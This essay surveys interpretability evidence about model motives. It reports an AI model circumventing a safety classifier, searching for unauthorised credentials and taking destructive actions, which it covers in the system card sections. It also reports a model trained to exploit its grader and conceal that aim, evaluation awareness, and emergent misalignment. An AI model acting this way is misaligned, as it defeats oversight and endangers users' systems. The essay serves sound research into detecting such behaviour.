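Privacy researchers face a similar problem when they suppress SAE features to stop models from revealing personal information. They commonly measure success by the rate at which a model leaks email addresses. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) uses random controls matched for coherence to test whether that rate can distinguish a specific intervention from a general disturbance.

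### What developers infer from internal features

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each new model, and some of these reports now use internal features as evidence about what a model knows or intends. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". It also found that the model doesn't always say that it may be in a test.

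Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how researchers reach such conclusions. They first found SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness by comparing pairs of contrasting texts. They then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A pipeline based on Claude removed cases where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

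The filtering is necessary because a 99% threshold flags many ordinary transcripts. If researchers monitored 50 independent features, $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%, of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. Using Claude to sort its own transcripts also adds uncertainty. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later report, argues that when evaluators come largely from the same model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

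One flagged transcript shows why an active feature doesn't establish a model's motive. After a safety classifier blocked a change that Mythos Preview was trying to make, the model planned a way around the block. Features related to evasion and secrecy became active, although the text mentioned neither. But a second tool, which turns activations into plain-language summaries, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The summarising tool can invent details, so it is also uncertain whether the model regarded the workaround as legitimate.

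In another transcript, Mythos Preview searched for credentials that nobody had given it, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Steering to suppress this feature reduced the searching, and the model did the task by ordinary means. Moderately amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and declined the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

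A researcher who only suppressed the feature might conclude that it causes the misbehaviour, while one who only amplified it might conclude that it prevents misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that the feature carries both the idea of the risky act and its bad connotation, so that at low levels the idea becomes more available to the model, while at high levels the connotation triggers a refusal. Anthropic supports this by noting that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, but the similarities are small, with a highest cosine of 0.13. Whether or not this explanation is right, the direction of a steering effect is a poor guide to what the feature does at its normal level.

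The report's evidence about destructive actions is stronger, because the steering results agree with what happens without steering. Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before the model did something destructive without permission, then steered the model as it continued from there. Most of the directions in this test were emotion and persona vectors, not SAE features. Steering towards calm emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, the positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless choices in similar situations.

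Anthropic measured each vector's effect by subtracting the rate of destructive actions under negative steering from the rate under positive steering. Both edits have the same magnitude, so damage that depends only on magnitude cancels out. Random vectors would still produce some difference, and testing a set of them would show how large a difference to expect by chance.

Evaluation awareness raises the harder question of whether a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial digest of the Mythos Preview report, says that Anthropic found internal signs of such suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. To learn whether the suspicion changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to suppress it. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, when Anthropic did this with the older Opus 4.6, the model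 became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, with limited effects on other tests.

Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to assist with misuse in deployment than its test results indicate. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same representations would also protect it outside tests. thezvi says the second interpretation shouldn't be difficult to test. Researchers could take genuine harmful requests from deployment and check whether the awareness features are active there. If they are, and suppressing them makes the model comply more often, that would support the second interpretation. The edit may also weaken the model's caution in general, and comparing it with random edits of the same size would help rule this out.

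This kind of evidence is recent. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was Anthropic's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability.

### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses features to explain a change in a model's character rather than a hidden ability. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on something narrow and bad, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers produced this in GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

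To find the cause, they ran an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o before and after this training and measured how each feature's average activity changed on 44 test questions. They then steered with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. A "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, had the strongest effect. Several of the others concern sarcasm.

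Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the badly trained models reduced their misalignment. The feature was also more active in every misaligned model the researchers examined than in any aligned one. It therefore passes more of the tests for reliance than most steered features do, because it is active without steering and suppressing it weakens the behaviour. But the researchers suppressed it as strongly as they could without making the answers incoherent. Returning the feature to its value before the bad training would test more directly whether the misaligned models rely on it.

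The "toxic persona" label explains only part of the behaviour. Amplifying that feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of faults found in any of the badly trained models.

The result closest to a *hidden* motive comes from models trained on mostly correct data. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Larger shares of bad data did lead to misaligned answers, so the feature gave an early warning. But a tendency too weak to appear on 44 questions is different from one that a model conceals. Wang and colleagues also describe their case as a relatively straightforward audit, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it easily, and could compare the model with its version from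 before the training.

Later work supports the general idea, though the results are messier. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) classifies by hand the 200 features that increased most and the 200 that decreased most in several other models. Most have no obvious connection to alignment and concern things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Still, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play increased in all the models, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity decreased. A few such features could appear in a list of 200 by chance, but it is harder to explain the same categories appearing in every model that way.

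The persona might cause the misalignment, or it might only describe a model that is already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before any misaligned training, then tests whether they are necessary for the misalignment and whether they are sufficient to produce it, with a matched random control for each test. This design is better suited to causal claims because the later misbehaviour can't have influenced the choice of directions.

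### When researchers know the hidden objective

Researchers can judge a method for finding hidden motives much more easily when they have planted the motive themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. They then used a blind game to test several strategies for discovering the objective. Anthropic later released an open version based on Llama 3.3 70B.

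*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a forum post, uses data from the open version to examine which features are active when the model conceals its objective. According to the follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, a comparison of 3,573 pairs of concealing and confessing answers found 43 features that were consistently more active during concealment. The difference appeared when the activations came from the model's answers alone, but not when they came from the whole conversation.

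The analysis corrects for the large number of features tested, but with this many pairs even a small difference can pass. The feature numbers go up to at least 57,634, so the correction requires a difference of roughly five standard errors. For 3,573 pairs, that is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{3573}} \approx 0.08$$

standard deviations of the paired differences. A feature could therefore be on the list and still be nearly useless for telling whether a particular answer conceals something.

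The features may also reflect how a concealing answer is worded. The follow-up describes one as "appreciative" deflection and another as deflection through stock self-description. A model that avoids a question by thanking the user will activate features for thanks, much as a refusal activates features for apologies. Some of the 43 features appeared only after the special training, but that training also taught the model new ways of answering, so the timing doesn't show that they represent a motive.

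Researchers know the planted objective, so they could check a steered model's answers against it. They would suppress the concealment features and ask the model what it is trying to do, then do the same with an ordinary Llama that has no such objective. If only the trained model names the right objective, the steering has revealed information about a real hidden aim. If the ordinary model also reports a secret aim, suppressing the features makes models say they are hiding something, and such a report from a model with an unknown history would be very weak evidence of a hidden motive.

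### Are a model's reports of experience sincere?

The most contested use of deception features concerns whether language models have subjective experience, a question with no known answer to check against. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input. When then asked about their direct experience, the models described one in 66% to 100% of trials. After prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, nearly all of them denied having any experience. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which also often reported experience after the history prompt and with no prompt.

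Berg and colleagues tested whether such reports were role-play, using Llama 3.3 70B and the same Goodfire features as the sandbagging experiment. In each trial they selected two to four features related to deception or role-play, steered with them all at once, and asked the model whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them.

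They argue that if the claims of experience were an act, amplifying the deception and role-play features should have produced more such claims. Taken at face value, they write, the result implies that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience". With the same steering, 44% of answers on TruthfulQA were truthful when the features were suppressed and 20% when they were amplified. They see this as a sign that the features track honesty in general. They do not claim that any current model is conscious.

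The argument depends on the feature labels, and the sandbagging experiment gives a reason for caution about them. In the same model and dictionary, amplifying an emoticon feature at strength 0.5 changed the results about as much as suppressing a misrepresentation feature at 1.0. Berg and colleagues steered several features at once, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6. Their controls changed the prompt or the subject, but they didn't steer with unrelated or random features. So it is unknown whether suppressing such features, for example ones for pirates and glass, would also have made Llama say yes. Goodfire deprecated its interface in February 2026, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

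Llama's answers under amplification suggest another explanation. The model called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication". Amplifying a feature often brings its topic into the text, and because the topic here is pretence, Llama may deny being conscious without being any less honest. The Mythos Preview results show a related problem, since amplifying a feature for a risky act could make the model more guarded about that act.

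The TruthfulQA result is inconclusive because it compares the model with the features amplified to the model with them suppressed. Amplification may have made the model say more false things, while suppression made it no more truthful than normal. The unsteered model's score would show whether this happened.

Berg and colleagues argue that steering doesn't only weaken the model's training to deny consciousness. If it did, suppressing the features should also have produced more of the violent, sexual or otherwise unwanted content that training discourages, and it didn't. This is reasonable evidence against a general loosening of the training. But the features affect more than honesty, since *amplifying* them raised the average toxicity rating from 1.00 to 2.05 on a five-point scale, although with only 20 trials per condition.

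They also point out that steering produced no claims of experience after the other prompts, which seems to tie the effect to self-reference. But a general push towards "yes" could give the same pattern. Going from 16% to 96% multiplies the odds of a yes by

$$\frac{0.96/0.04}{0.16/0.84} = 126$$

Suppose the odds of a yes after the history prompt are 1 to 10,000. Multiplying them by 126 gives a probability of about 1.2%, so 20 trials would most likely produce no yes. The self-referential prompt may bring the odds close enough to even for steering to change the answer. It also tells the model to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations", and the usual denial fits that description.

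Other writers disagree about how much the result shows. A critique on the technology site Habr raises the possibility that the researchers switched off something other than deception. *Claude and performative uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the finding, accepts that the deception features may be inaccurate, and *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey, treats this kind of evidence as weak on its own. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* reached the conclusion in its title by a different method, asking models of up to 70 billion parameters roughly 130 questions about experience and checking their answers with classifiers trained on their activations.

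Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could describe experiences by imitating human writing without representing this internally as role-play. In that case, suppressing deception features would not stop the imitation. Even a perfect honesty feature would only make the model report what it represents as true, and its representation of its own experience could be wrong.
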